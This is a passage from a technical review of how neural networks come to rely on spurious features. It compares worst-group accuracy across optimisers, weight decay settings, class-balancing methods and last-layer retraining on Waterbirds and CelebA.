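
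The single-neuron calculation also gives the time at which the core weight overtakes the spurious one. If the spurious weight starts at its balance point and the core weight starts at a small value w₀, this time is approximately

log(√g / w₀) / (2p(1 − p)g), where g = log(p/(1 − p))

With w₀ = 0.01, the crossing comes at about 13 for p = 0.9, 18 for 0.95, 59 for 0.99 and 404 for 0.999, again in units of the learning rate times the number of steps. So a stronger correlation delays the crossing but can't prevent it while p is below 1. This agrees with Qiu and colleagues, whose network learned the core function even at 0.99.

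LaBonte and Muthukumar end their analysis when the core feature's contribution overtakes the spurious feature's. When we continue their equations numerically for p = 0.95, the spurious contribution falls from about 2.1 at that point to about 1.5 by the time the core contribution reaches 7. It approaches 1.47, as in the linear model, although the contribution is now a product of two weights. This supports the balance-point explanation for a simple nonlinear case, but it is only an illustration because one neuron carries both features in these equations, whereas the simulated networks used separate neurons.

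*Bias in Motion*, a 2024 paper by Jain, Nobahari and colleagues, derives the training dynamics of a linear classifier on high-dimensional data that mixes several sub-populations. Different properties of the sub-populations affect the classifier at different times, and the group it favours can change as training continues, even though it has no hidden neurons. An early bias towards one group is therefore weak evidence that the bias will last.

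### Adam and ordinary gradient descent on Boolean data

The experiments so far used stochastic gradient descent (SGD). Adam's steps don't shrink in proportion to the gradient, so saturation should affect it less. *The Rich and the Simple* (Vasudeva, Lee and colleagues, 2025) compared the two optimisers on Boolean data of the kind Qiu and colleagues introduced.

Their inputs had 50 coordinates. The core feature was a staircase of degree 8, and the spurious feature was a single coordinate that matched the label 90% of the time. They trained a small three-layer network for 80,000 epochs on a fixed set of 10,000 examples, chose the best learning rate for each optimiser, and averaged over five runs.

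Adam reduced the decoded spurious correlation much further than SGD did. At a comparable training loss, it was 0.78 for SGD and 0.36 for Adam, while the decoded core correlation was 0.51 for SGD and 0.87 for Adam. The training curves show that both networks learned the spurious feature early. The SGD network retained it while slowly learning part of the core feature, whereas the Adam network soon lost most of the spurious feature.

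These figures come from the setting where SGD did worst. Vasudeva and colleagues also tried three other ways of initializing the weights. The table gives the results at the end of training.

| Initial weights | Optimiser | Test accuracy | Decoded core correlation | Decoded spurious correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal, full scale | SGD | 89.5% | 0.51 | 0.81 |
| Normal, full scale | Adam | 99.2% | 0.95 | 0.20 |
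| Normal, one tenth scale | SGD | 96.1% | 0.81 | 0.76 |
| Normal, one tenth scale | Adam | 99.2% | 0.95 | 0.36 |
| Normal, one hundredth scale | SGD | 95.0% | 0.75 | 0.95 |
| Normal, one hundredth scale | Adam | 99.3% | 0.96 | 0.30 |
| Uniform (software default) | SGD | 95.5% | 0.75 | 0.49 |
| Uniform (software default) | Adam | 99.0% | 0.94 | 0.31 |

Adam did better than SGD in every case, but the gap in decoded spurious correlation ranged from 0.18 to 0.65. The SGD figures also varied considerably between runs. With the default initial weights, for example, their standard deviation was 0.20, slightly more than the gap between the two optimizers.

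The networks trained with SGD and Adam differed even at similar training loss. If Adam had merely moved faster along the same path, they should have looked alike once their losses matched. The optimisers evidently reached different solutions, or at least fitted the groups in a different order. This makes it less convincing that small gradients trap the spurious weight under SGD and that Adam frees it.

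Vasudeva and colleagues' theory supports the same conclusion. They study a two-layer network trained on clusters of points, where a straight boundary uses one coordinate and a better, bent boundary uses two. They prove that gradient descent finds the straight boundary, while a simplified version of Adam that uses only the sign of each gradient finds a bent one. The proof uses a linear loss, under which an example's influence stays constant however large its margin becomes. Examples therefore can't saturate, so vanishing gradients can't explain this difference between the optimisers.

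The Boolean comparison is also a poor test of the freezing claim because the SGD networks never fully learned the core feature. Even with a last layer fitted to decode that feature, their core correlations were 0.51 to 0.81, which correspond to accuracies of about 76% to 90%. Because their training set was fixed, they may have memorised some of the roughly 1,000 minority examples. The networks of Qiu and colleagues saw fresh examples and fully learned the core feature, so the two sets of experiments concern different stages of learning.

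A drop in decoded correlation doesn't necessarily mean that the last layer has reduced its spurious weight. In the two-weight model, an optimiser that follows the sign of the gradient would still have the same balance point, because the gradient on the spurious weight changes sign there. Adam could reduce the spurious weight's share by making the core weight grow faster, without lowering the spurious weight any further. In the Boolean experiments, the hidden layers lost information about the spurious feature, which the two-weight model can't reproduce because its inputs are fixed.

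On images, the size of Adam's advantage depended on the dataset. It was large on Dominoes, where each image shows a handwritten 0 or 1 above a photograph of a car or a truck. The vehicle determines the label, and the digit matches the label in 95% of images. Vasudeva and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on these images from random initial weights. Worst-group accuracy was 0.8% with SGD and 14.2% with Adam. Refitting the last layer on balanced data raised it to 71.0% for SGD and 84.7% for Adam.

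Adam's advantage over SGD was much smaller on Waterbirds and CelebA. Both experiments used a ResNet-50 fine-tuned from ImageNet weights and the checkpoint with the best worst-group accuracy on validation data. On Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy was 72.0% with SGD and 73.4% with Adam. On CelebA, it was 67.6% with SGD and 68.2% with Adam. Both differences are smaller than the variation between Adam runs.

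Pretraining may explain why Adam helped so little on these two datasets. Qiu and colleagues found that a network with random initial weights failed to learn the core feature of Waterbirds, while pretrained networks had low spurious correlations throughout training. A pretrained network can already represent birds when training begins, so it can use the core feature without first building up a large spurious weight. It therefore starts closer to the model in which both weights grow together than to the one that learns the core feature late.

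## Worst-group accuracy over long runs of plain training

Theory allows three outcomes for a pretrained network's worst-group accuracy late in training. If the spurious weight freezes and the core weight slows down with it, accuracy should level off soon after the network fits its training set. If the core weight keeps growing with the logarithm of time, as it does in the two-weight model, accuracy should rise slowly. If the network has memorised its minority examples and training leads to a solution that uses the background, accuracy should stay low or fall.

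These predictions differ only for the phase after zero training error. Before that, the network still misclassifies some minority examples, whose gradients exceed one half and pull strongly against the spurious weight, so accuracy can rise under every theory. A recovery counts against the freezing claim only if it continues after the network has fitted those examples.

### The first epoch and the last

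Sagawa and colleagues (2019) compared short and long runs of plain training. They trained a ResNet-50, starting from ImageNet weights, by SGD with momentum, in batches of 128, with weight decay of 0.0001 and no data augmentation. The learning rate was 0.001 on Waterbirds and 0.0001 on CelebA. The long runs lasted 300 epochs on Waterbirds and 50 on CelebA, and the short runs lasted one epoch with the same settings. The learning rate stayed fixed, so a short run should match the first epoch of a long one apart from random variation, and we can treat the two results as points on the same training curve.

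The table gives worst-group accuracy for these runs, for runs with much stronger weight decay (1.0 on Waterbirds and 0.1 on CelebA), and for group DRO, which minimises the loss of the worst group. The MultiNLI runs used the language model BERT.

| Dataset | Run | Plain training, on training data | Plain training, on test data | Group DRO, on test data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 1 epoch | 7.1% | 6.7% | 86.0% |
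| Waterbirds | 300 epochs | 100% | 60.0% | 76.9% |
| Waterbirds | strong weight decay | 35.7% | 21.3% | 84.6% |
| CelebA | 1 epoch | 14.2% | 25.0% | 88.3% |
| CelebA | 50 epochs | 99.9% | 41.1% | 41.1% |
| CelebA | strong weight decay | 40.4% | 37.8% | 86.7% |
| MultiNLI | 3 epochs | 78.6% | 66.0% | 77.7% |
| MultiNLI | 20 epochs | 99.9% | 65.7% | 66.4% |

On both image datasets, plain training improved worst-group test accuracy, by 53 percentage points on Waterbirds and 16 on CelebA, but it still ended far below average test accuracy. On CelebA, the average rose only from 94.6% after one epoch to 94.8% after 50, so the average alone would not have revealed the worst-group improvement.

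But the first point comes much too early to test the freezing claim. At 7.1% accuracy, the network classified only 4 of the 56 training waterbirds on land correctly, so nearly all the minority examples that could correct the spurious weight still had large gradients. The whole rise may have happened before the network fitted them. Sagawa and colleagues describe the final training loss as vanishing but give no value for it, and their table doesn't show when training error reached zero or how accurate the network was then.

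One epoch of Waterbirds is also only 38 updates, compared with 1,272 on CelebA. Early in training, a network tends to predict the more common class, and waterbirds make up only 23% of the Waterbirds training set. Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021) point out in *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy* that class imbalance and group imbalance occur together in these datasets. Blond people are 15% of the CelebA training set, and its worst group also belongs to the rarer class. Part of the early deficit in worst-group accuracy may therefore arise because the network rarely predicts the rarer class, and part of the recovery because it starts to predict that class more often, with no change in how much it relies on the background or on gender.

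### How much of the fit carried over to new images

In the table, plain training raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds by 93 points on the training data and 53 points on the test data, so more than half of the gain carried over to new images. On CelebA, the gains were 86 and 16 points, so less than a fifth carried over. On MultiNLI, worst-group accuracy rose by 21 points on the training data but did not improve on the test data.

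These ratios are rough. The worst group in training may not be the worst at test, and the first-epoch training figures are probably too low. Average accuracy on Waterbirds after one epoch was 86.2% in training but 93.8% at test, as we would expect if the training figure is an average over an epoch in which the network was improving fast. The MultiNLI runs also used a learning rate that decays over the run, so the short run differs from the start of the long one. Still, the large difference between the two image datasets suggests that the CelebA network memorised most of its training images of blond men, while the Waterbirds network learned more that applies to new birds.

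The runs with strong weight decay bear more directly on saturation. On Waterbirds, the penalised network classified only 20 of the 56 training waterbirds on land correctly. The other 36 had negative margins and therefore gradients above one half. The network's worst-group accuracy was 21.3%, compared with 60.0% for the network that fitted every training example. It should have been higher, not lower, if vanishing gradients were the main obstacle to removing spurious weight. Strong weight decay also keeps the core weight small, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of gradient size, but it shows that large minority gradients are not enough to produce good worst-group accuracy.

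Group DRO moved in the opposite direction. On CelebA it scored 88.3% after one epoch and 41.1% after 50, the same as the final score of plain training. It lost its whole lead, which it should have mostly kept if a network's final reliance on gender were built up early and then frozen. On Waterbirds it kept a lead of 17 points, though its own accuracy fell by 9 points.

High worst-group accuracy early in DRO training doesn't prove that the network gave gender little weight. A network can also raise its accuracy on blond men by predicting "blond" more readily for everyone, which would be consistent with the lower average test accuracy after one epoch of DRO (91.8%, against 94.6% under plain training). But whatever kept the worst group accurate at first was lost as the network fit the training set. On CelebA, final worst-group accuracy seems to depend more on how the network fits its last examples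 than on where it started.

### Sampling noise and wrong labels

The CelebA recovery is probably real. It amounts to 74 correct answers instead of 45 among 180 test images, and the standard error of the difference is about 5 points if we treat the two results as independent. Each CelebA score has a standard error of nearly 4 points, so two networks have to differ by about 10 points before sampling noise becomes an unlikely explanation. The worst group of Waterbirds has 642 test images, so its standard error is smaller, at about 2 points.

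Two checkpoints from one run are easier to compare because they classify the same images, so only images whose classification changes add noise to the difference. Suppose that between two CelebA checkpoints, 20 images of blond men go from wrong to right and 10 go from right to wrong. Accuracy on this group rises by 5.6 points, with a standard error of 3.0 points. The standard error would be 5.3 points with independent test sets, but even with the smaller error, this gain isn't enough to establish a trend from two checkpoints.

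Worst-group accuracy also varies between repeated runs. Idrissi and colleagues trained each configuration five times, changing the data order and the initial last layer, and under plain training the standard deviation was 1.0 point on Waterbirds and 3.7 on CelebA. All five runs used the same test images, so this variation is in addition to the sampling error. A slow late rise like the one the two-weight model predicts could easily go unnoticed in a single CelebA curve.

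Waterbirds also contains some wrong labels, which can sustain spurious weight on their own. Sagawa and colleagues chose each bird's background according to its label, so a landbird mislabeled "waterbird" usually appears over water. The background then matches the label but the bird does not. In the simple model, the margin of such an image is s − c, and its gradient pushes the spurious weight up and the core weight down.

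With a core contribution of 6 and a spurious contribution of 2.94, each of the 240 minority images has a gradient of about 0.045, while a mislabelled majority image has a gradient of about 0.96. We calculate that only 11 mislabelled images, or 0.24% of the majority, would cancel the net downward push on the spurious weight until the network memorises them. So if the spurious weight stops falling on Waterbirds, a handful of wrong labels may be cancelling the push, even though most of the training set has saturated.

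### What the best checkpoint hides

Many studies report worst-group accuracy at the epoch where it was highest on validation data. This is sensible for comparing training methods, but it omits the changes late in training that matter here.

Sagawa and colleagues report both final and best-epoch results, which roughly limit how high the peak could have been. In a separate comparison, they searched over three strengths of weight decay and picked the best epoch by worst-group validation accuracy. Plain training reached 63.7% on Waterbirds and 47.8% on CelebA. The search included the standard weight decay of 0.0001, so the standard run probably did not peak much higher. Its final scores of 60.0% and 41.1% are 3.7 and 6.7 points lower, with standard errors of about 2.7 and 5.2 points for the differences. With these settings, worst-group accuracy under plain training evidently rose to near its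 final level and did not collapse afterwards. It is unknown when accuracy reached that level or whether it was still rising at the end.

Idrissi and colleagues trained for even longer, up to 360 epochs on Waterbirds and 60 on CelebA. They also used SGD, but tried 50 random combinations of learning rate, weight decay and batch size. At the best combination and epoch, plain training reached a worst-group accuracy of 85.5% on Waterbirds and 79.7% on CelebA. These scores are 22 and 32 points above the best checkpoints of Sagawa and colleagues, who also trained an ImageNet-pretrained ResNet-50 with an unweighted loss.

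A low score under plain training is therefore not a fixed property of either dataset. Differences this large would be hard to reconcile with a theory in which every long run ends with the same frozen weight. The usual freezing claim doesn't specify how much weight has built up by the time the examples saturate, so different settings could leave different amounts. They could also change how much the network memorises, or whether training stops when worst-group accuracy happens to be high. A score of 85.5% at the best of 360 epochs could come from a curve that was still rising at the end or one that peaked early and then fell.

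Choosing the epoch and settings also depends heavily on knowing the groups. When Idrissi and colleagues selected models by average validation accuracy instead of worst-group accuracy, the mean worst-group accuracy of plain training over four datasets fell by 15.6 points, from 73.5% to 57.9%. Someone who doesn't know which feature is spurious would probably get a result closer to 57.9%.

Sometimes a run has no good checkpoint to select. Idrissi and colleagues illustrate this with a linear classifier on artificial data, where the spurious feature agrees with the label in 90% of examples and has four times the scale of the core feature. The data also include 1,200 noise features, enough to memorise individual examples. The core feature alone would separate the classes almost perfectly, but even at its best iteration, plain training used the spurious feature for the majority and the noise features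 for the minority. In such cases, a freeze at the end of training isn't needed to explain the problem, because it is present throughout.

Izmailov and colleagues did not tune their plain runs for worst-group accuracy, and they list separate early-stopped results only for other training methods. Their 68.8% on Waterbirds is therefore probably close to an end-of-run value. It lies between the 60.0% of Sagawa and colleagues and the tuned 85.5%, but we can't tell from a single value whether accuracy rises or falls over a long run.

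Other studies stop much sooner. *Data Debiasing with Datamodels (D3M)* (2024) trains for at most 20 epochs on Waterbirds and at most 10 on CelebA hair colour. With batches of 32, 20 epochs of Waterbirds is about 3,000 updates, compared with about 11,400 in Sagawa and colleagues' long run. Runs this short are reasonable for comparing methods but too short to reveal a slow change after training error reaches zero.

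Qiu and colleagues tracked training on Waterbirds and CelebA over time, but their default runs aren't strictly plain training because they give more weight to the rarer class on Waterbirds and sample it more often on CelebA. Their epochs are also hard to compare with those in other papers. On Waterbirds, each of their epochs has 500 images, about a tenth of the training set, so the 300 epochs used by Sagawa and colleagues correspond to nearly 2,900 epochs in Qiu and colleagues' runs.

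### A network that stayed at 7 to 9%

One recent result looks like a much stronger case of persistence. In *Norm-Hierarchy Transitions in Representation Learning*, Truong and Truong (2026) trained a network on Waterbirds for 100 epochs with six strengths of weight decay, from 0.0001 to 1.0. Worst-group accuracy was between 7.2% and 9.3% at every setting. Three runs with a weight decay of 0.1 averaged 8.2%, with a standard deviation of 0.7 points.

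They wanted to test a theory of how networks abandon shortcuts. The theory assumes that a solution based on the spurious feature has larger weights than one based on the core feature. Once the network has fitted its training data and the loss gradient has vanished, weight decay keeps shrinking the weights, until the network has to move to the solution with the smaller norm. With learning rate η, weight decay λ, and squared norms V₁ for the spurious solution and V₂ for the core solution, the delay is proportional to

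log(V₁/V₂)/(ηλ)

If this were right, it would undermine the freezing argument's premise that only the minority examples push the spurious weight down. Weak weight decay would leave the network stuck, moderate decay would free it after a delay, and very strong decay would prevent it from learning.

The Waterbirds network had six convolutional layers, fewer than 300,000 parameters and random initial weights. We should take this into account before treating its result as evidence for either view. The optimiser was AdamW, a version of Adam that applies weight decay separately from the gradient step, and the learning rate fell along a cosine curve from 0.001 to 0.00001. The table compares these runs with the pretrained ones. Idrissi and colleagues report scores for the best epoch, so their rows have no early or final value.

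| Study | Dataset | Network | Optimiser | Epochs | After 1 epoch | Best checkpoint | End |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sagawa and colleagues | Waterbirds | Pretrained ResNet-50 | SGD, fixed rate | 300 | 6.7% | 63.7% | 60.0% |
| Sagawa and colleagues | CelebA | Pretrained ResNet-50 | SGD, fixed rate | 50 | 25.0% | 47.8% | 41.1% |
| Idrissi and colleagues | Waterbirds | Pretrained ResNet-50 | SGD, tuned rate | 360 | – | 85.5% | – |
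| Idrissi and colleagues | CelebA | Pretrained ResNet-50 | SGD, tuned rate | 60 | – | 79.7% | – |
| Truong and Truong | Waterbirds | Small network, random weights | AdamW, cosine schedule | 100 | – | – | 7.2–9.3% |

The small network had to learn to tell a gull from a sparrow using fewer than 5,000 images, and the randomly initialised network of Qiu and colleagues also failed at this task. The simplest explanation of the 7 to 9% is that the small network never learned to recognise the birds. It ended about where the pretrained ResNet-50 of Sagawa and colleagues was after 38 updates. The freezing claim therefore doesn't apply to this case.

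We also don't know whether the network had saturated, because Truong and Truong report weight norms for the Waterbirds runs but not training loss or training accuracy by group. If the network still misclassified most of its minority training images, those images still produced large gradients, and vanishing gradients did not cause the low score.

Several of the runs could not have tested the theory anyway, because their weight decay was too weak. Training on Waterbirds for 100 epochs with a batch size of 64 takes about 7,500 updates. We calculate from the learning-rate schedule that a weight decay of 0.01 shrinks the weights by less than 4% over the run, and the two weaker settings shrink them by less than 0.5%. Only the three strongest settings have a substantial shrinking effect. A weight decay of 0.1 alone would shrink the weights by about a third, but the measured norm grew throughout.

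Truong and Truong explain the result differently. They argue that the network encodes the background at every level, from colour and texture to scene layout, so the spurious and core solutions don't differ clearly in norm and the theory predicts no improvement. This may be true, but a network that can't recognise birds would produce the same scores.

The theory comes from a preprint that contradicts itself on the central assumption. In its formal definition, the spurious solution has the larger norm, but a later remark gives it the smaller norm to explain why training reaches it first. The analysis by Nagarajan and colleagues supports the second version for linear classifiers with a small minority group, since using the spurious feature reduces the total norm.

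The proof also covers only the size of the weights, not what the network computes with them. In a linear classifier, shrinking every weight by the same factor leaves the spurious share and all the predictions unchanged. And the proof assumes that the loss gradient is exactly zero at a solution, which never happens with cross-entropy at finite weights. As weight decay shrinks the weights, the margins shrink too, and the gradients grow until they balance the decay. The network can then settle at a fixed spurious share, as the two-weight model does with weight decay.

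Experiments on images with a planted cue also gave mixed results. Truong and Truong added coloured borders to CIFAR-10 images, with the colour matching the class 95% of the time, and tested the networks on images without borders. The small network did best with the weakest weight decay, reaching 58 to 69% accuracy, compared with 55 to 58% for moderate values, the range where, according to the theory, the network should switch to the core feature. In a ResNet-18 with batch normalisation, which rescales the signals inside the network, the moderate value did best, with 78.1% accuracy compared with 73.9% for weaker and 74.7% for stronger weight decay, but this comparison used only one random seed.

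They also trained the small network to recognise smiles in CelebA, with blond hair as the spurious feature. Worst-group accuracy stayed above 86% from epoch 20 to the end of training at epoch 100, and the final averages over two runs were 89.1%, 88.0% and 87.0%, from the weakest weight decay to the strongest. The curve is again flat, but at a high level, and the network has clearly learned to recognise smiles. Hair colour is probably a much weaker cue for smiling than gender is for hair colour, so there may have been little spurious weight to freeze or remove.

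## Worst-group accuracy over long runs with class-balancing or reweighting

On both Waterbirds and CelebA, the group with the lowest accuracy under plain training usually belongs to the rarer class. Balancing the classes is therefore an obvious remedy, and it doesn't require knowing which feature is spurious. On CelebA it helps at first, but two of the three usual methods lose the gain if training continues. This decline is harder to reconcile with frozen weights than the curves from plain training are.

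### Three ways to balance classes

Before training, subsetting discards random images from the larger class until both classes are the same size. Upsampling keeps every image but picks each training example by choosing a class with equal probability and then an image from that class. Upweighting multiplies the loss of every image in the smaller class by the ratio of the class sizes, which is 3.31 on Waterbirds and 5.71 on CelebA.

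On average, all three methods give each group the same share of the total weight in the loss. They differ in how many distinct images the network sees. We calculated both from the group counts.

| Dataset | Group | Share of weight, plain training | Share of weight, balanced classes | Distinct images, upsampling or upweighting | Distinct images, subsetting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Waterbird on land | 1.2% | 2.5% | 56 | 56 |
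| Waterbirds | Landbird on water | 3.8% | 2.5% | 184 | about 56 |
| CelebA | Blond man | 0.9% | 2.9% | 1,387 | 1,387 |
| CelebA | Non-blond man | 41.1% | 24.1% | 66,874 | about 11,700 |

Class-balancing leaves the proportions within each class unchanged, so groups can remain imbalanced. Blond women, for example, still outnumber blond men by about 16 to 1.

### The collapse on CelebA

LaBonte and colleagues (2024) compared the three methods with unbalanced training. They fine-tuned a ConvNeXt-V2 Base, a convolutional network with 88 million parameters, from ImageNet weights. They used AdamW with a batch size of 32, a weight decay of 0.0001 and a learning rate that fell from 0.00001 along a cosine curve. They trained for 100 epochs on Waterbirds, to a training loss of roughly 0.0001, and for 20 epochs on CelebA, to roughly 0.001. They ran each configuration with three random seeds and didn't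 stop early.

The CelebA runs had about three times the usual number of updates, roughly 102,000 by our calculation. Weight decay shrinks the weights by only about 0.005% over such a run, so it can hardly have affected the outcome.

On CelebA, worst-group accuracy under upsampling and upweighting fell sharply during training, which LaBonte and colleagues call a catastrophic collapse. Neither method beat the unbalanced baseline by the end. Subsetting avoided the collapse and reached 74.1%. The same thing happened on CivilComments, where a language model labels online comments as toxic or not, and the spurious feature is whether a comment mentions an identity such as a religion or race. Accuracy under upsampling and upweighting also collapsed on CelebA when LaBonte and colleagues replaced the ConvNeXt with a ResNet or a Swin Transformer, another type of image network.

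On Waterbirds, subsetting did worst, while upsampling reached 79.9%. LaBonte and colleagues attribute subsetting's result to a reduced proportion of landbirds on water, a small minority within the larger class. But the table shows that this group's share of the weight falls from 3.8% to 2.5% under all three methods. Only subsetting also discards images, including about 128 of the group's 184, so losing distinct images is the more likely cause.

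The 2024 study shows the unbalanced baseline as a curve, so the clearest final figures come from earlier work. In *Towards Last-layer Retraining for Group Robustness with Fewer Annotations*, LaBonte, Muthukumar and Kumar (2023) trained a ResNet-50 with SGD on the same two image datasets, again without early stopping. On CelebA, final worst-group accuracy was 44.1% without balancing and 66.3% with upsampling, a difference equal to 40 of the 180 test images of blond men. On Waterbirds, the results were nearly equal, at 72.4% and 72.6%.

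In 2023, upsampling still had a 22-point lead on CelebA after about a third as many updates as in the 2024 runs. LaBonte and colleagues say it did worse in 2024 because they trained longer. This is plausible, but they also changed the network and the optimiser.

The 2023 study also reported that worst-group accuracy fell during training on CivilComments. This contradicted an assumption behind Just Train Twice, that worst-group accuracy starts low and improves. Just Train Twice trains a network briefly and then trains a second one with extra weight on the examples the first got wrong. According to the 2024 study, worst-group accuracy also fell in the earlier CelebA runs, and upsampling caused both declines.

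### Is repeated sampling the cause?

In their paper, LaBonte and colleagues say they believe the network overfits the blond men because upsampling repeats these images so often and upweighting counts them so heavily. They state this as fact in a conference poster, without a further test. We calculate that over 20 epochs, upsampling shows the network each blond image about 67 times and each non-blond image about 12 times, while plain training shows it every image 20 times.

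Some of their other results fit this explanation. They propose "mixture balancing", which discards part of the larger class and then upsamples the remaining data, so it repeats the smaller class less often than upsampling alone does. This greatly reduced the collapse on CelebA and did slightly better than upsampling alone on Waterbirds (81.1% against 79.9%). Well-tuned early stopping also appeared to reduce the collapse.

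But repetition can't be the whole explanation. Upsampling repeats blond women as often as blond men, and the unbalanced network did just as badly on the worst group without any extra repetition. The comparison with subsetting may also be unfair. The paper lists a single epoch count for each dataset. If subsetting used the same count, its CelebA run had only 30% as many updates, and part of its stability could come from shorter training.

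The 2023 study made a cleaner comparison by training only the last layer, on held-out images. On CelebA, worst-group accuracy was 73.7% with upsampling and 74.6% with subsetting, a difference smaller than the variation between runs. A last layer has far less room to memorise images than a whole network. The two methods thus gave very different results only where memorisation was easy.

Zhang (2025) found in *Group Robustness Under the Microscope* that balancing the groups instead of the classes doesn't prevent the collapse. With a ResNet-50 on CelebA, worst-group accuracy again dropped sharply during training under both upsampling and upweighting. By our calculation, group-balanced upsampling shows each image of a blond man about 29 times per epoch.

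This result rules out one explanation of the class-balanced runs, which is that the majority examples could sustain some spurious weight because gender still predicts hair colour in the weighted data. Balancing the groups removes this correlation, and the balance point in the two-weight model is then zero. The collapse must therefore have another cause, and the leading candidate is memorisation of the minority examples.

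However, memorisation doesn't make larger networks worse in general. In 2024, LaBonte and colleagues fine-tuned pretrained networks of several sizes and found that worst-group accuracy generally improved with size when the balancing method suited the dataset. Among networks that fitted the whole training set, the gain was as much as 12 percentage points. With no balancing or the wrong method, larger networks did about the same or worse. On Waterbirds with mixture balancing, Zhang reports worst-group accuracy of 69.2% for the smallest ConvNeXt, which has 3.4 million parameters, and 81.1% for the Base model.

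### What a falling curve implies

Frozen weights would leave accuracy flat, so a prolonged fall means that the network is still changing, in a way that harms blond men.

The 2024 runs are a weak test of freezing under ordinary gradient descent because they used AdamW, whose steps don't shrink in proportion to the gradient. Worst-group accuracy reportedly declined in the 2023 CelebA runs too, and those are stronger evidence because they used SGD. In both studies the learning rate approached zero at the end of training, so a curve that levels off in the last few epochs isn't evidence of saturation.

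A fall in worst-group accuracy doesn't by itself establish that the spurious weight is growing. The weight would grow if the network were moving towards a memorising solution, as in the private-coordinate model. But a network could also lose accuracy on blond men without relying more on gender. Balancing the classes makes the network more likely to classify an unclear image as blond. If this effect fades as the network memorises its training images, the network will go back to classifying unclear images of blond men as non-blond.

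If the network relied more on gender, it would do worse on blond men but not on blond women, whereas if it became less likely to answer "blond", it would do worse on both. Worst-group accuracy covers only the blond men, so a drop in it wouldn't show which change had happened.

### Why weights in the loss lose their effect

Upweighting gives an example a weight q in the loss. Under the exponential loss, which cross-entropy approaches at large margins, this has the same effect as reducing the example's margin by a constant:

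q · exp(−m) = exp(−(m − ln q))

For a blond CelebA image with q = 5.71, the constant is 1.74, which is large relative to margins near zero but small relative to margins around 20. Since a linear classifier's margins keep growing after it separates the training data, the weights affect how fast it fits each example but not the max-margin classifier it approaches.

Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, give this reasoning for linear models and report that the effect of the weights also diminishes in neural networks. Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021) formalize the result in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*. *Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM* (2022) also covers weights that change during training and approach fixed values.

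The private-coordinate model shows how slowly the effect fades. We solved it for the weak core signal from the earlier example, with c = 0.2, r = 10 and 240 minority examples. All weights start at zero and follow gradient flow on the exponential loss. The minority has 5% of the weight in the loss under plain training and 50% under reweighting.

| Majority margin | Spurious share, plain training | Spurious share, equal group weights |
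|---|---|---|
| 2 | 7.93 | 2.22 |
| 5 | 3.48 | 2.30 |
| 10 | 2.84 | 2.33 |
| 20 | 2.58 | 2.34 |
| infinite | 2.36 | 2.36 |

Reweighting reduces the spurious share by 72% when the majority margin is 2, but only by 9% when it is 20. Both runs approach the same classifier, which gets unseen minority examples wrong.

This could explain why upsampling and upweighting ended no better than unbalanced training on CelebA, just as group DRO ended level with plain training there. The explanation only requires the example weights to delay an outcome that the network reaches anyway, not to make the network overfit blond men more than it would under plain training.

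However, the model doesn't reproduce the size of the collapse. Most of the convergence in the table comes from plain training improving, while the spurious share under reweighting rises only slightly. This may be because the model starts memorising at the first step. A network that learned shared features first and memorised details later could have a much lower spurious share early in a reweighted run, so its accuracy could fall further afterwards.

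The theory also doesn't predict when the effect should disappear, because convergence to the max-margin classifier is very slow. In *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025) trained last layers on held-out images with SGD and no weight decay. After ten times the standard number of steps, the layers had still not reached the max-margin solution. A collapse within 20 epochs therefore doesn't mean the network is close to its theoretical limit.

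### How the effect fades in networks

Experiments on networks have measured the fading effect of weights more directly than worst-group accuracy can. *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift* (2025) trained networks to distinguish cats from dogs in CIFAR-10, with different weights on the two classes. Early in training, the share of test images classified as dogs corresponded to the weights, but the differences between networks shrank as training continued. The study also tracked predictions on the other eight CIFAR-10 classes and on random images, and concluded that the effect of the weights vanishes.

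This supports the idea that a class-balanced network can lose its early tendency to answer "blond". But the task had no planted spurious feature, so we can't tell from the results whether reliance on such a feature also changes.

Byrd and Lipton found that an L2 penalty and batch normalisation preserved some of the effect of reweighting, while dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training, did not. According to *A Short Survey on Importance Weighting for Machine Learning* (2024), how much of the effect returns depends on settings unrelated to the importance weights. An L2 penalty helps because it keeps the margins finite, so ln q stays significant beside them. This agrees with the 2020 finding by Sagawa and colleagues that strong weight decay improved worst-group accuracy in large reweighted models. The penalty in the ConvNeXt runs that collapsed was far too weak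 to do this. Batch normalisation alone doesn't prevent the collapse, since Zhang's ResNet-50 collapsed even with it.

The theory also requires that the model can separate the training data and the gradient fades exponentially. With a polynomial-tailed loss, a weight rescales the margin instead of shifting it, so its effect need not fade. Class weights can also still matter when only the last layer trains. In the 2023 study, a last layer refitted on 9,934 held-out CelebA images reached 41.9% worst-group accuracy without class balancing and 73.7% with it. The layer probably couldn't fit every image or didn't train long enough to reduce the effect of the weights.

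### Refitting the last layer after a long run

Refitting the last layer can also test whether low final worst-group accuracy comes from old weights that persist in that layer. A new last layer doesn't inherit those weights, so if they were the problem, refitting on the same training images should improve worst-group accuracy. The 2023 study refitted the last layer of networks trained with class-balanced upsampling, separately on the training images and on held-out images, with balanced classes in both cases.

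| Dataset | Original network | New last layer, training images | New last layer, held-out images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 72.6% | 71.0% | 77.4% |
| CelebA | 66.3% | 66.9% | 73.0% |
| CivilComments | 60.2% | 61.9% | 77.9% |

Refitting the layer on the training images changed worst-group accuracy by no more than the variation between runs, so the low score doesn't depend on weights left over from early training in that layer. Refitting on held-out images gave better results, but these figures somewhat overstate the gain because they are the best of four ways of splitting the data.

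The difference between training and held-out images is consistent with memorisation. If the features contain memorised details of the training images, a new last layer can use those details to fit the minority again, but it can't do this with images the network has never seen. The experiment doesn't rule out freezing in the earlier layers, because refitting the last layer leaves them unchanged.

Hill and colleagues took this further by fitting a new last layer, on class-balanced held-out images, to CelebA networks that had done very badly after training with upweighting. This brought worst-group accuracy to within one standard deviation of the best class-balanced network, so the core feature was evidently still available in the representation. They attribute the poor performance to the dynamics of training the whole network, not to the class distribution.

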